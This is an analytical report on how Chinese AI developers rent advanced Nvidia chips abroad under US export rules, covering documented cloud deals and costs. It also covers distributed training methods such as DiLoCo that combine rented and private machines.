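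Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, that listing does not cover Zhipu's Singapore unit if the unit is legally distinct and BIS has not listed it by name. If the rule returns, the listing will cover the unit as long as Zhipu owns at least half of it. The change would add little for the most advanced chips, because the headquarters rule already covers the subsidiary of a Beijing company. The Affiliates Rule would matter more for other goods and software under the EAR, but it would not make cloud rental an export.

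### Four companies compared

The table applies the tests to four invented companies. Its fourth column assumes that the Affiliates Rule is in force and that every Chinese company holding shares is on the Entity List. Most Chinese companies are not on the list, so in practice the answer in that column would usually be "not covered".

| Company | Registered in | Ultimate parent's headquarters | 50 percent rule | Who controls it |
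|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer owns 100% | Singapore | China | Covered | The developer |
| A holding firm owns 60%, and a Chinese parent owns 60% of that firm | Malaysia | Almost certainly China | Covered | The Chinese parent |
| Two Chinese companies own 45% and 10% | Malaysia | Unclear | Covered, at 55% | Depends on votes and agreements |
| Chinese founders moved their company to Singapore | Singapore | Singapore, if the head office really moved | Not covered | The founders |

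Every test except registration connects a wholly owned subsidiary to China. If the developer holds the shares directly, the subsidiary's ACRA profile lists the developer as the shareholder.

In the 60% chain, the Chinese parent is entitled to only 36% of the subsidiary's profits (0.6 × 0.6). But it normally controls both firms, because it can outvote all other shareholders in the holding firm, and the holding firm can outvote all others in the subsidiary. The tier-by-tier method under the Affiliates Rule gives the same result. The parent can be difficult to identify, however. The Malaysian register will show the holding firm as a 60% shareholder, but if that firm is in a place that does not publish shareholder lists, the accounts or the customer's own statement may be the only way to find out who owns it.

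The company with two Chinese shareholders is the hardest to classify. If Malaysian investors own the other 45%, the two Chinese companies together have a majority, but neither has one alone, and the term "ultimate parent company" does not suggest adding up the stakes of unrelated shareholders. If the company also has its head office in Kuala Lumpur, it can plausibly argue that it has no Chinese parent. That argument could fail if a shareholders' agreement lets the Chinese company with a 45% stake appoint most of the board.

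The Entity List result depends just as much on the details. If only the 45% holder is on the list, the total listed stake falls below half, which raises a red flag but doesn't trigger an automatic restriction. The 10% stake is also too small to count by shareholding in Malaysia's beneficial ownership register, although its holder would appear in the ordinary list of shareholders.

The headquarters test applies to companies, so the founders' nationality does not determine where a company that moved to Singapore is headquartered. Manus, an AI agent developer with Chinese founders, made such a move in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. A company has a good case that its headquarters is in Singapore if its executives, board and most of its staff have moved there and it has no Chinese parent. The case is weak if the founders changed the registration but still run everything from Beijing.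 A research subsidiary left in Beijing complicates this, since it could count as headquartered in China even if its parent is in Singapore.

A provider cannot determine most of this from the company's documents. It would have to learn where the executives work and who makes the decisions, and those facts can change after it opens the account.

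## What is documented about Chinese use of foreign clouds

Cloud providers publish little, so what outsiders know about their Chinese customers comes from procurement notices, company filings, customs records, leaked contracts and unnamed insiders. Reporters have described leases worth billions of dollars with Oracle and regional cloud operators, but the best-documented cases at AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are offers and small purchases.

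### Offers from Google and Microsoft

In July 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering to rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China to Chinese companies, including AI start-ups. Many smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia were also open to Chinese customers.

This is good evidence that Google and Microsoft considered the business lawful, but weak evidence of how many chips they rented out, since an offer open to any start-up could lead to ten thousand rented chips or none. It also does not show whether the customers used offshore subsidiaries, which the export rules at the time did not require.

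### Eleven Chinese buyers

A month later, Reuters published evidence of actual purchases. Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld reviewed more than 50 tender documents for *Exclusive-Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*. Chinese public bodies use these documents to invite bids or record who won. At least 11 state-linked bodies had sought restricted American technology or cloud services over the previous year. Four named AWS, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries.

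Eight of the 11 wanted computing power, according to a Reuters list that ThePrint published. Most asked for Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. US rules bar both chips from China.

| Buyer | What it sought | Price in yuan | Supplier or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS account with A100 and H100 servers | 200,000 | Yunda Technology |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 | Xiamen Hanwei; AWS denies any use of restricted chips |
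| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing for its language model, GeoGPT | 184,000 | The lab says it did not buy |
| A Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Unknown | Hefei Advanced Computing Center; cloud provider unknown |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | Four months on one server with eight A100s | 196,000 | Shenzhen Yunbing |
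| Tsinghua University | At least ten servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 | Beijing Parallel Technology |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year cloud account with A100s | Unknown | Inner Mongolia Tongfang |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four A100 servers | Unknown | Purchase unconfirmed |

These are small sums. Shenzhen University's 200,000 yuan was then worth about $28,000. Southern University of Science and Technology paid roughly 8.4 yuan ($1.17) per chip-hour, and at that price Shenzhen University could have bought about 24,000 chip-hours. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 25 million chip-hours even on the faster H100, a thousand times as many.

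At the same price, the Fujian college's 85,000 yuan would rent 4,000 A100s for only about two and a half hours, so its tender is less alarming than it sounds. The college was presumably describing what an AWS account could reach. AWS told Reuters that most of the tender was for skills training and that the small part related to cloud services used none of the restricted chips.

The Suzhou institute's request for 4,000 chips is the only one near the scale of serious model training. Reuters could not find out which cloud provider filled it. The servers may have been in China, where some operators still had A100s from before the controls.

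Of the four AWS cases, Shenzhen University's is the only one in which a buyer is recorded as having bought access to restricted chips and nobody has publicly disputed the purchase. Zhejiang Lab says it bought nothing, AWS disputes the Fujian college's purchase, and the fourth organization used its account to access a finished model. Neither Shenzhen University nor its intermediary replied to Reuters. AWS said it complied with all applicable US laws, and the university's purchase doesn't contradict that, because renting the chips through the cloud was not a violation at the time.

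The review covered only bodies that have to publish their tenders. Alibaba, ByteDance and the Singapore subsidiaries of private companies don't have to, so the small sums are weak evidence of what such companies rent. Two former Amazon executives told Reuters that Amazon had dedicated sales teams for Chinese clients at home and overseas, which suggests a larger business than a few university accounts.

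### Renting chips and buying a finished model

The other three organizations wanted to use American AI models. The National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA, which helps Chinese companies design chips, spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude 3. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens for OpenAI models on Azure through a local reseller. The carmaker Changan looked for a reseller that could set up similar accounts, though Reuters could not tell whether it bought any.

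Buying model access is quite different from renting chips, though news coverage often conflates the two. Someone who rents chips can run any program on them, including one that trains a new model, and can download the result. A customer who buys model access sends text and receives an answer. The model's weights stay with the provider, which also decides what chips to use. The customer can train another model on the answers, but still needs chips to do it. Sichuan University's 40 million tokens are about as much text as 300 novels.

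The limits on model access come mainly from the developers' own terms. In 2024 Anthropic told Reuters that it did not allow customers or end users in China, but that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a supported country could use Claude. Anthropic has since stopped accepting such subsidiaries. OpenAI said only that its own services were not supported in China and that Microsoft's policies governed the Azure version. After Reuters contacted Amazon, the company added notes to dozens of its Chinese-language posts saying that some services were not available in its China regions, and deleted several other posts.

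Two years later, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply AI services directly to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the sales were legal because US rules did not broadly cover listed companies' overseas subsidiaries.

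Google's confirmation matters because it came from the seller and concerned a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the kind of customer that could presumably also rent chips from Google. The confirmation does not show whether the subsidiary did so.

### Oracle's much larger leases

The largest reported contract between a Chinese company and an American cloud provider is with Oracle. On 30 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had leased about 100,000 advanced AI chips from Oracle for five years. The chips are in several data centers in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026) puts the value at about $7 billion, with about 30% due upfront. The Financial Times relied on people familiar with the deal, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

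Tencent executives said that computing capacity would go first to training larger versions of Hunyuan, the company's language model, and then to running them (Dina, 2026, *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*). Tencent's cloud business might later rent some of it out, which would make Tencent an intermediary between Oracle and the end users of that capacity.

Seven billion dollars for 100,000 chips over five years comes to about $1.60 per chip-hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the going rate for an H100 on a one-year contract at about $2.80 per hour. Tencent may have received a large discount for its size and prepayment, or it may be renting older chips. Neither Tencent nor Oracle has said which chips they are or whether Nvidia made them.

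If the chips are H100s, all 100,000 working together could train the 400-billion-parameter model in about eleven days. Tencent could not easily use them that way because they are in several buildings, but 20,000 in one place could train the model in less than two months. Even if the unconfirmed report overstates the number of chips, this is enough capacity for a leading developer. Neither company has commented, so it is not known which Tencent company signed the lease.

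ByteDance may be an even bigger customer. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, published by SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote that they believed ByteDance was Oracle's largest GPU customer. They also wrote that it was widely believed in the industry that most of Oracle's GPU capacity in Southeast Asia went to ByteDance, and they credited the relationship with turning Johor into a major AI hub. They expected the two companies' largest shared site to draw 600 to 700 megawatts within a year.

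These are estimates, though informed ones, because SemiAnalysis tracks data centers site by site and sells the results to investors. ByteDance's head of infrastructure engineering did appear at Oracle's customer event in 2025, which at least confirms the relationship. According to CRN Asia's *Tik Tok and OpenAI confident of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure capabilities*, the talk was about TikTok's network. TikTok also needs many chips to recommend videos, so ByteDance could be Oracle's largest GPU customer without training any language models there.

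### Training in Southeast Asia

The November 2025 article in The Irish Times linked offshore rental more directly to language models. It reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers. Chinese companies usually leased the capacity from non-Chinese owners. DeepSeek was an exception because it trained its models in China, where it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans took effect.

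Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the Financial Times, which first published the article. The article did not identify the owners of the data centers, so readers can't tell from it how much of this training took place at Oracle and how much at regional cloud operators. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a later Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, also describes many Chinese laboratories training their models through data centers in places such as Malaysia and Indonesia.

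Some of the smaller providers are easier to identify:

- Tencent has used Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company, which OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025) describes as legal under the rules of the time. Tom's Hardware puts the deal at more than $1.2 billion, for chips in Japan and Australia.
- ByteDance supplied nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of Nscale, a British cloud company. Dina takes the figure from Nscale's own filings, which makes it one of the firmest in this field.
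- Moonshot, a Beijing developer, used Blackwell chips in Thailand, according to the White House. It has also discussed renting at least 8,000 in Europe to serve users, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports from the Financial Times.

The same article describes Chinese technology groups as the biggest clients of Southeast Asian data centers. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. One Singapore-based group complained to the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, which suggests that Chinese companies are more than a small part of its business.

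The best-known case of offshore training is fairly small. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. According to Asia Times' account of the story, they rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process the data. The Journal found no apparent breach of any law.

Flying large datasets in can be faster than sending them over the internet. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, takes about three months to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, but only an afternoon to fly over in a suitcase. A trained model is far smaller than its training data, so it is easy to send home over the internet.

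If each server held eight chips, the engineers had about 2,400 chips. Even with H100s, they would have needed about fourteen months to train the 400-billion-parameter model, so they were probably training something smaller or adapting an existing model. The trip is an example of how offshore training can work, but it doesn't show how common it is.

### ByteDance and Aolani

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a far larger plan in Malaysia, under which ByteDance would use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Aolani Cloud, a regional cloud operator. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) describes the hardware as 500 racks, which would hold 72 chips each, and puts its value at more than $2.5 billion. Measured by TPP, 36,000 B200s equal about 82,000 H100s.

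ByteDance wanted the cluster for research and development, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia said it had no objection and the deal complied with US export controls. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but its statement matched the usual reading of the rules at the time.

W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reports that Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million of hardware, so the order would have been about 25 times everything it already had. It is hard to believe that a company of that size would order so many chips, or that a bank would lend it the money, without a commitment from ByteDance. Aolani would own the servers, but it would be buying them to rent to ByteDance.

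The headline figure is for a planned cluster that may never have become operational. In November 2026, after the new US rule, bankers were reassessing whether to finance Aolani's purchase of chips for ByteDance, so at least part of the money had not yet been provided. TechRepublic calls Aolani Malaysian, while the Wall Street Journal calls it Singapore-based. It could easily be registered in one country and run its machines in the other.

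### Megaspeed and Apex

More is public about Megaspeed, the Singapore operator suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, than about any other provider. Reuters obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. Many of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Apex is the clearest documented example of a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary signing contracts for AI computing.

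Bloomberg found in Singapore's company register that Apex and Megaspeed signed a service agreement in January 2024. Someone close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that Megaspeed was to rent computing power to Alibaba under the agreement. That June, Apex prepaid up to $474 million, with shares in Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as collateral. Megaspeed's first recorded imports of Nvidia servers came within a week of the payment, according to customs data in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

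The prepayments later became much larger. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), an itemised Reuters account of the records, lists these entries among the dealings between Apex and Megaspeed:

- a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules, from March 2025
- a second deposit, of $1.52 billion, for 440 Blackwell systems, from the same month
- a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules
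- a $1.1 billion supplement for 44,820 petaflops of capacity, due by the end of February 2026
- monthly service agreements of about $14 million to $16 million each, in late 2024.

Speedmatrix bought servers from Aivres Systems, a California manufacturer with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres was also due to supply Aolani. Some of Speedmatrix's purchases closely match Apex's contracts. It ordered 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million, and Apex's $445 million agreement covers the same number of modules. Speedmatrix also ordered 249 newer GB300 modules. Nvidia rates a GB300 rack of 72 chips at 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, and 249 times 180 is 44,820, the exact capacity in Apex's $1.1 billion supplement.

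Two exact matches are unlikely to be coincidences. They suggest that Megaspeed bought particular machines to fill particular orders from Alibaba's subsidiary. The argument that such chips were "for" the customer under the 2023 headquarters rule is much stronger when the purchase order and the rental contract list the same quantity.

Apex also appears to have paid for much of the hardware in advance. Each March 2025 deposit came to about $3.45 million per system, while Speedmatrix's GB300 modules cost about $3.8 million each with their extra components. The systems may not have been the same model, so the comparison is rough, but a deposit of that size would cover most of a system's price. People close to these deals told Bloomberg and CNA (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*) that prepayment is common in the industry. That may well be true, but a customer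 that prepays most of the hardware's cost and takes the operator's business as collateral is also acting as its lender.

The $13.3 billion total is easy to misread because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. If Speedmatrix bought a server and Megaspeed then rented it to Apex, both contracts could count towards the total. It also includes an $897 million data center lease in Malaysia and about $300 million of cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. Malaysian and Indonesian trade records give a better idea of the hardware. Bloomberg analyzed them and found about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, which made Megaspeed the largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

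Megaspeed's largest orders from Aivres add up to roughly 70,000 chips, assuming eight in each ordinary server and 72 in each GB300 module. If Aivres filled them all, Megaspeed's operation would have been about the same size as Tencent's Oracle lease, but Reuters could not establish which orders were filled. The GB300 order is especially doubtful because it dates from July 2025, and Mint's *US blacklists Alibaba-linked Apex Enterprise, Megaspeed, 5 others* reports that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the month before.

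### Rental, smuggling and the Entity List

Three claims about Megaspeed often appear together, and the evidence for them differs. The internal records, the register filings and the collateral all support the first claim, that Apex contracted for a very large amount of computing capacity.

Alibaba probably then used the capacity remotely, though this is less certain. The evidence is a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed rented much of its computing power to Alibaba. Reuters could not identify the end users from the documents, or tell whether Chinese companies had used the machines remotely. Apex could also have passed some capacity on to other users.

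The most serious claim is that Megaspeed helped send chips into China. People familiar with the situation told the Wall Street Journal that it had arranged shipments worth billions of dollars. Reuters found no sign in the internal records that hardware had reached China, although a contract approval would be unlikely to mention smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

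US authorities have investigated Megaspeed since 2024. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies, including Speedmatrix and Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, to the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing equipment to unauthorised users. Such a listing does not require proof of smuggling. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous because Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", and said it would pursue every legal avenue to protect its rights.

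In its statement, Alibaba denied diversion but did not dispute the rental. It had little reason to, because Washington had allowed such deals for years. For the same reason, the contracts would not by themselves be evidence of a crime, even if all of them were genuine and complete.

### Which channel is large

The four AWS entries in the Reuters tender review total just over one million yuan, or about $150,000, including a purchase that Zhejiang Lab says it never made. Tencent's reported lease from Oracle is worth more than 40,000 times as much. The large documented deals are long leases of thousands of chips, either from Oracle or from a regional cloud operator that may have bought the chips for one Chinese customer.

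Part of this difference probably comes from what reporters can see. A small operator that imports billions of dollars of servers leaves customs records, and it may have to register the collateral it gives its customer. Aolani's plans attracted notice because they were enormous for a company of its size. If AWS rented 5,000 chips in an existing data center to a Singapore subsidiary, it would need no new shipment, loan or public filing, and the revenue would be a small part of AWS's total.

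Commercial incentives also suggest that the difference is real. Chinese developers have wanted to rent large blocks of linked chips for years at a time, and Oracle and the regional operators have built data centers for such customers. AWS, Microsoft and Google have plenty of other demand for their newest chips, including their own, so they have less need for a large Chinese lease, though this doesn't rule one out.

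There is little evidence, most of it indirect, that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore or Malaysia have rented chips directly from AWS, Microsoft or Google to train large models. Google and Microsoft offered chips to Chinese companies in 2024, AWS had sales teams for Chinese clients overseas, and Google sells AI services to Chinese companies' Singapore subsidiaries today. Direct rental for training was possible, but only the providers and their customers might know how much of it took place.

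## Training on rented capacity combined with private machines

Until November 2026, on the usual reading of US rules, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could rent any chip that a US cloud company would rent to it. What it could train depended on how many linked chips it could get at once, and for how long. If it couldn't get enough, the company could try to add private machines, meaning AI servers that it owns or leases for itself. It could spread a single training run over the rented and private machines, or use them for different stages of the work. There is no public record of a Chinese company spreading one run over both. Several seem to divide the stages between countries, though the reports leave out most of the details.

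### Ways of renting

An on-demand customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time, but gets a machine only if one is free. Spot machines are idle capacity that the provider rents out at a discount and can take back at short notice. A reserved contract commits both sides for a long period, often a year or more. With block rental, the customer books machines for fixed dates and pays in advance.

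In early 2026, on-demand rental was sold out for every type of GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and customers who already had machines kept them even as prices rose. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and then to about $2.80 in August.

Chinese developers also had reason to reserve capacity early because Washington might restrict remote use of Nvidia chips. In early November 2026, a large Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to reserve chips overseas before any restriction, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, a Reuters story with unnamed sources. Smaller laboratories were considering approaching operators in Southeast Asia.

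AWS rents machines in blocks of up to 64, and one organisation can hold up to 256 machines on any date, according to its *Capacity Blocks for ML*. At eight chips per machine, that is up to 512 chips per block and 2,048 in total. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead for as long as six months, as AWS (2026) announced in June, but they can't cancel.

AWS puts the machines within a block close together on a fast network. A thousand chips take two blocks, which might not be next to each other, so even a customer who rents everything from AWS could have a slow connection between the two parts of its cluster. A company that wanted more chips, or a guarantee that they were all in one place, would have to negotiate a private contract.

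### What the Singapore and Malaysia regions offer

Google Cloud has the best published selection of GPUs in Singapore, listing machines with A100s, H100s and, in its A4 series, the newer B200s. It lets customers book GPUs for set dates wherever it offers them. Google lists no GPU zone in Malaysia.

AWS offers no Capacity Blocks in Singapore or Malaysia. The nearest are in Jakarta and offer H100s and H200s. The price tracker in RunsOn's *p5 EC2 instance family* shows no on-demand H100 machines in either country, but RunsOn's *P4DE Instance Family* lists older A100 machines in Singapore.

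Azure is harder to assess. Cloud Mercato's *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5 by Microsoft Azure* lists single-H100 machines in Azure's Southeast Asia region, in Singapore, at about $9.07 an hour. These suit small jobs, because large training runs need the fast links between eight-chip machines. Microsoft opened its Malaysian region in May 2025 and describes the infrastructure as "AI-ready", a term that doesn't specify which chips are available.

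The lists don't cover private contracts, and a Singapore subsidiary can rent in Jakarta or Virginia if nothing suitable is available nearby. Still, the lists suggest that Malaysia matters for offshore training because of Oracle and the regional cloud operators. The AWS and Microsoft regions there seem to contribute little.

### What one run costs

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful yardstick because its developer published the details. DeepSeek trained the model in China in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

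6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A thousand H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed supply:

1,000 × (989.5 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Dividing one by the other gives about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. A thousand chips running for 96 days is about 2.3 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million for its entire training, so the estimate is in the right range. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. The limit on how many chips an organisation can hold in AWS blocks is, by coincidence, also 2,048.

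The price of renting an H100 depends heavily on the terms. The table's prices come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* (August 2026), from an IntuitionLabs update (October), from RunsOn (November), and from CloudPrice's *Standard_ND96isr_H100_v5* (November).

| Terms | Price per H100-hour | 2.3 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| AWS spot, Virginia | $2.60 | $6.0 million |
| One-year contract, market rate | $2.80 | $6.5 million |
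| AWS block, Jakarta (August) | $4.72 | $10.9 million |
| AWS block, United States (October) | $5.97 | $13.8 million |
| AWS on-demand, Virginia | $6.88 | $15.9 million |
| AWS on-demand, Jakarta | $9.50 | $22.0 million |
| Azure on-demand, eastern United States | $12.29 | $28.5 million |

The two cheapest rows are somewhat misleading. AWS can reclaim spot machines during a run, and it is unlikely to have a thousand of them idle for three months. A one-year contract for 1,000 chips costs about $24.5 million, whether or not the customer has work for them after day 96. The contract is cheaper than renting at AWS's October block price only if the company uses the chips for more than about 170 days.

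Large customers pay less than list price. Reports of Tencent's Oracle lease imply a price of $1.60 per chip-hour, at which the same run would cost under $4 million. These sums exclude failed attempts, smaller experiments, storage and salaries, which can easily cost more than the final run.

Newer chips save time more than money. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much work as an H100, so a thousand of them would finish the training run in about 42 days, but in August AWS charged 2.4 times as much to rent one in its US regions. On the wider market, the later B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. That is about $3 for the work an H100 does in an hour.

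### How this compares with the runs of 2026

DeepSeek-V3's training run was small by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 150 times as many. A thousand H100s would need 40 years to do that. The computing used to train leading models has grown about 4.8-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. If the trend has held, the largest runs of 2026 used more than 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

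Running a small cluster for longer helps only up to a point. Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months is uneconomic, because hardware and methods improve so quickly that a developer would do better to start later. In nine months, 1,000 H100s could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A customer that rented H100s up to AWS's published limit for six months would get about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the computation required to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

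A Singapore subsidiary using ordinary block rental could therefore have trained a good model, or adapted a larger one with public weights, but it could not have kept up with the leading American developers. Keeping up takes a lease on the scale of Tencent's, which covers 100,000 chips. If those chips are H100s and could all work together, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months.

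### One run across several sites

Combining sites could make up for a shortage of chips in any one place. The simplest method, data parallelism, gives every site a full copy of the model and a different share of the training text. At each step, the sites average their parameter updates before applying them, so all copies stay identical.

Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 500 rented H100s and 500 private ones, using four million tokens per step. The computation for each step takes about four seconds. Each site must then send its update, which is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so the transfer takes 112 seconds. The chips would be idle more than 96% of the time.

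A developer can buy a much faster connection, and companies that own several data centers can link them with dedicated fibre. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a link is less practical for a developer that rents half its chips from a provider with no reason to build it.

The alternative is to communicate less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "Distributed Low-Communication", which works in rounds:

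1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own text for some number of steps, often several hundred, and ends up with slightly different parameters, θₘ.
3. Each site sends the difference between its starting and finishing parameters.
4. The system averages the differences over all M sites: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
5. It updates θ using this average, along with some of the movement from earlier rounds ("momentum"), and sends the result to every site.

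With 500 steps per round, the two sites in the example would train for about 35 minutes and then exchange updates for 112 seconds, so they would spend about 5% of the time waiting.

The method also makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average is not quite as good as one model trained continuously. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), so a developer needs about 1.5 times as much for the same result. For the DeepSeek-sized run, that would add more than a million chip-hours, or about $7 million at AWS's October block price. The loss grows with the number of sites, so two sites should lose much less than eight.

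Later versions mostly try to reduce the remaining waiting time. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges the model in pieces while training continues, and shrinks each number to four bits. Epoch AI estimates the combined bandwidth saving at about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism. However, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, describes DiLoCo's synchronisation as bandwidth-heavy and easily disrupted by a slow or failed site.

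### Mixing chips and adding machines partway

A company that combines rented and private machines would probably have different chips in each place, and might have the rented ones for only part of the training run. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo handles both problems. Each site trains at its own speed, and a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site fails, the others continue training, and the failed site catches up when it returns.

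*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training, a difference small enough to be noise.

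Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's own chips, with the slowest group running 18% behind the fastest. The system did useful work 84% of the time when every group had to wait for the others, and 100% of the time with the flexible method. The model's scores on text and images were about the same either way.

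In another experiment, four groups of chips were always available and others joined for part of the run. The total amount of computing was fixed, so the only possible gain was speed. When the extra machines doubled the capacity, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the time it took without them. Ordinary data parallelism took slightly longer with the extra machines than without them, because it lost so much time moving the model and synchronising distant sites.

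This is the closest published experiment to a company adding rented servers to its own for a few months. The result is encouraging, but the model was tiny by current standards and Google controlled every machine. The 18% difference in speed is also small compared with the gap between an A100 and an H100, which is about three times as fast. A developer could compensate for that gap by putting more A100s in one group, as Google did with its chips. Google did not test anything like a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which would also bring different software and number formats.

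It is also unclear whether similar scores mean equally good models. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that researchers had mostly compared how well such models predict text and had rarely tested them on practical tasks after fine-tuning. Douillard, Rush and colleagues have since compared benchmark scores directly and say that their method does not harm later training. Their largest comparison with conventional training used a 9-billion-parameter model.

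### The largest runs so far

Several groups outside the big companies have trained models over the ordinary internet. The American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. Each site worked alone for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates for seven, so communication took about 16% of the time. In 2025, Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 1.2 trillion tokens.

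*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run with published results, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens with volunteers who could join and leave freely. Each volunteer needed at least eight B200s. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, far more often than in the original DiLoCo, so they had to compress the updates heavily.

The compression splits each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers. A participant sends only the 64 largest changes from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32, a reduction of about 146 times. The participant stores the rest and adds it to later updates, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. For the 70-billion-parameter example, a compressed update would be about 1.9 gigabytes and would cross a 10-gigabit connection in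 about 1.5 seconds instead of 112.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2 on some other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning (75.9% to 80.4%). The two models used different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet. The Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would get.

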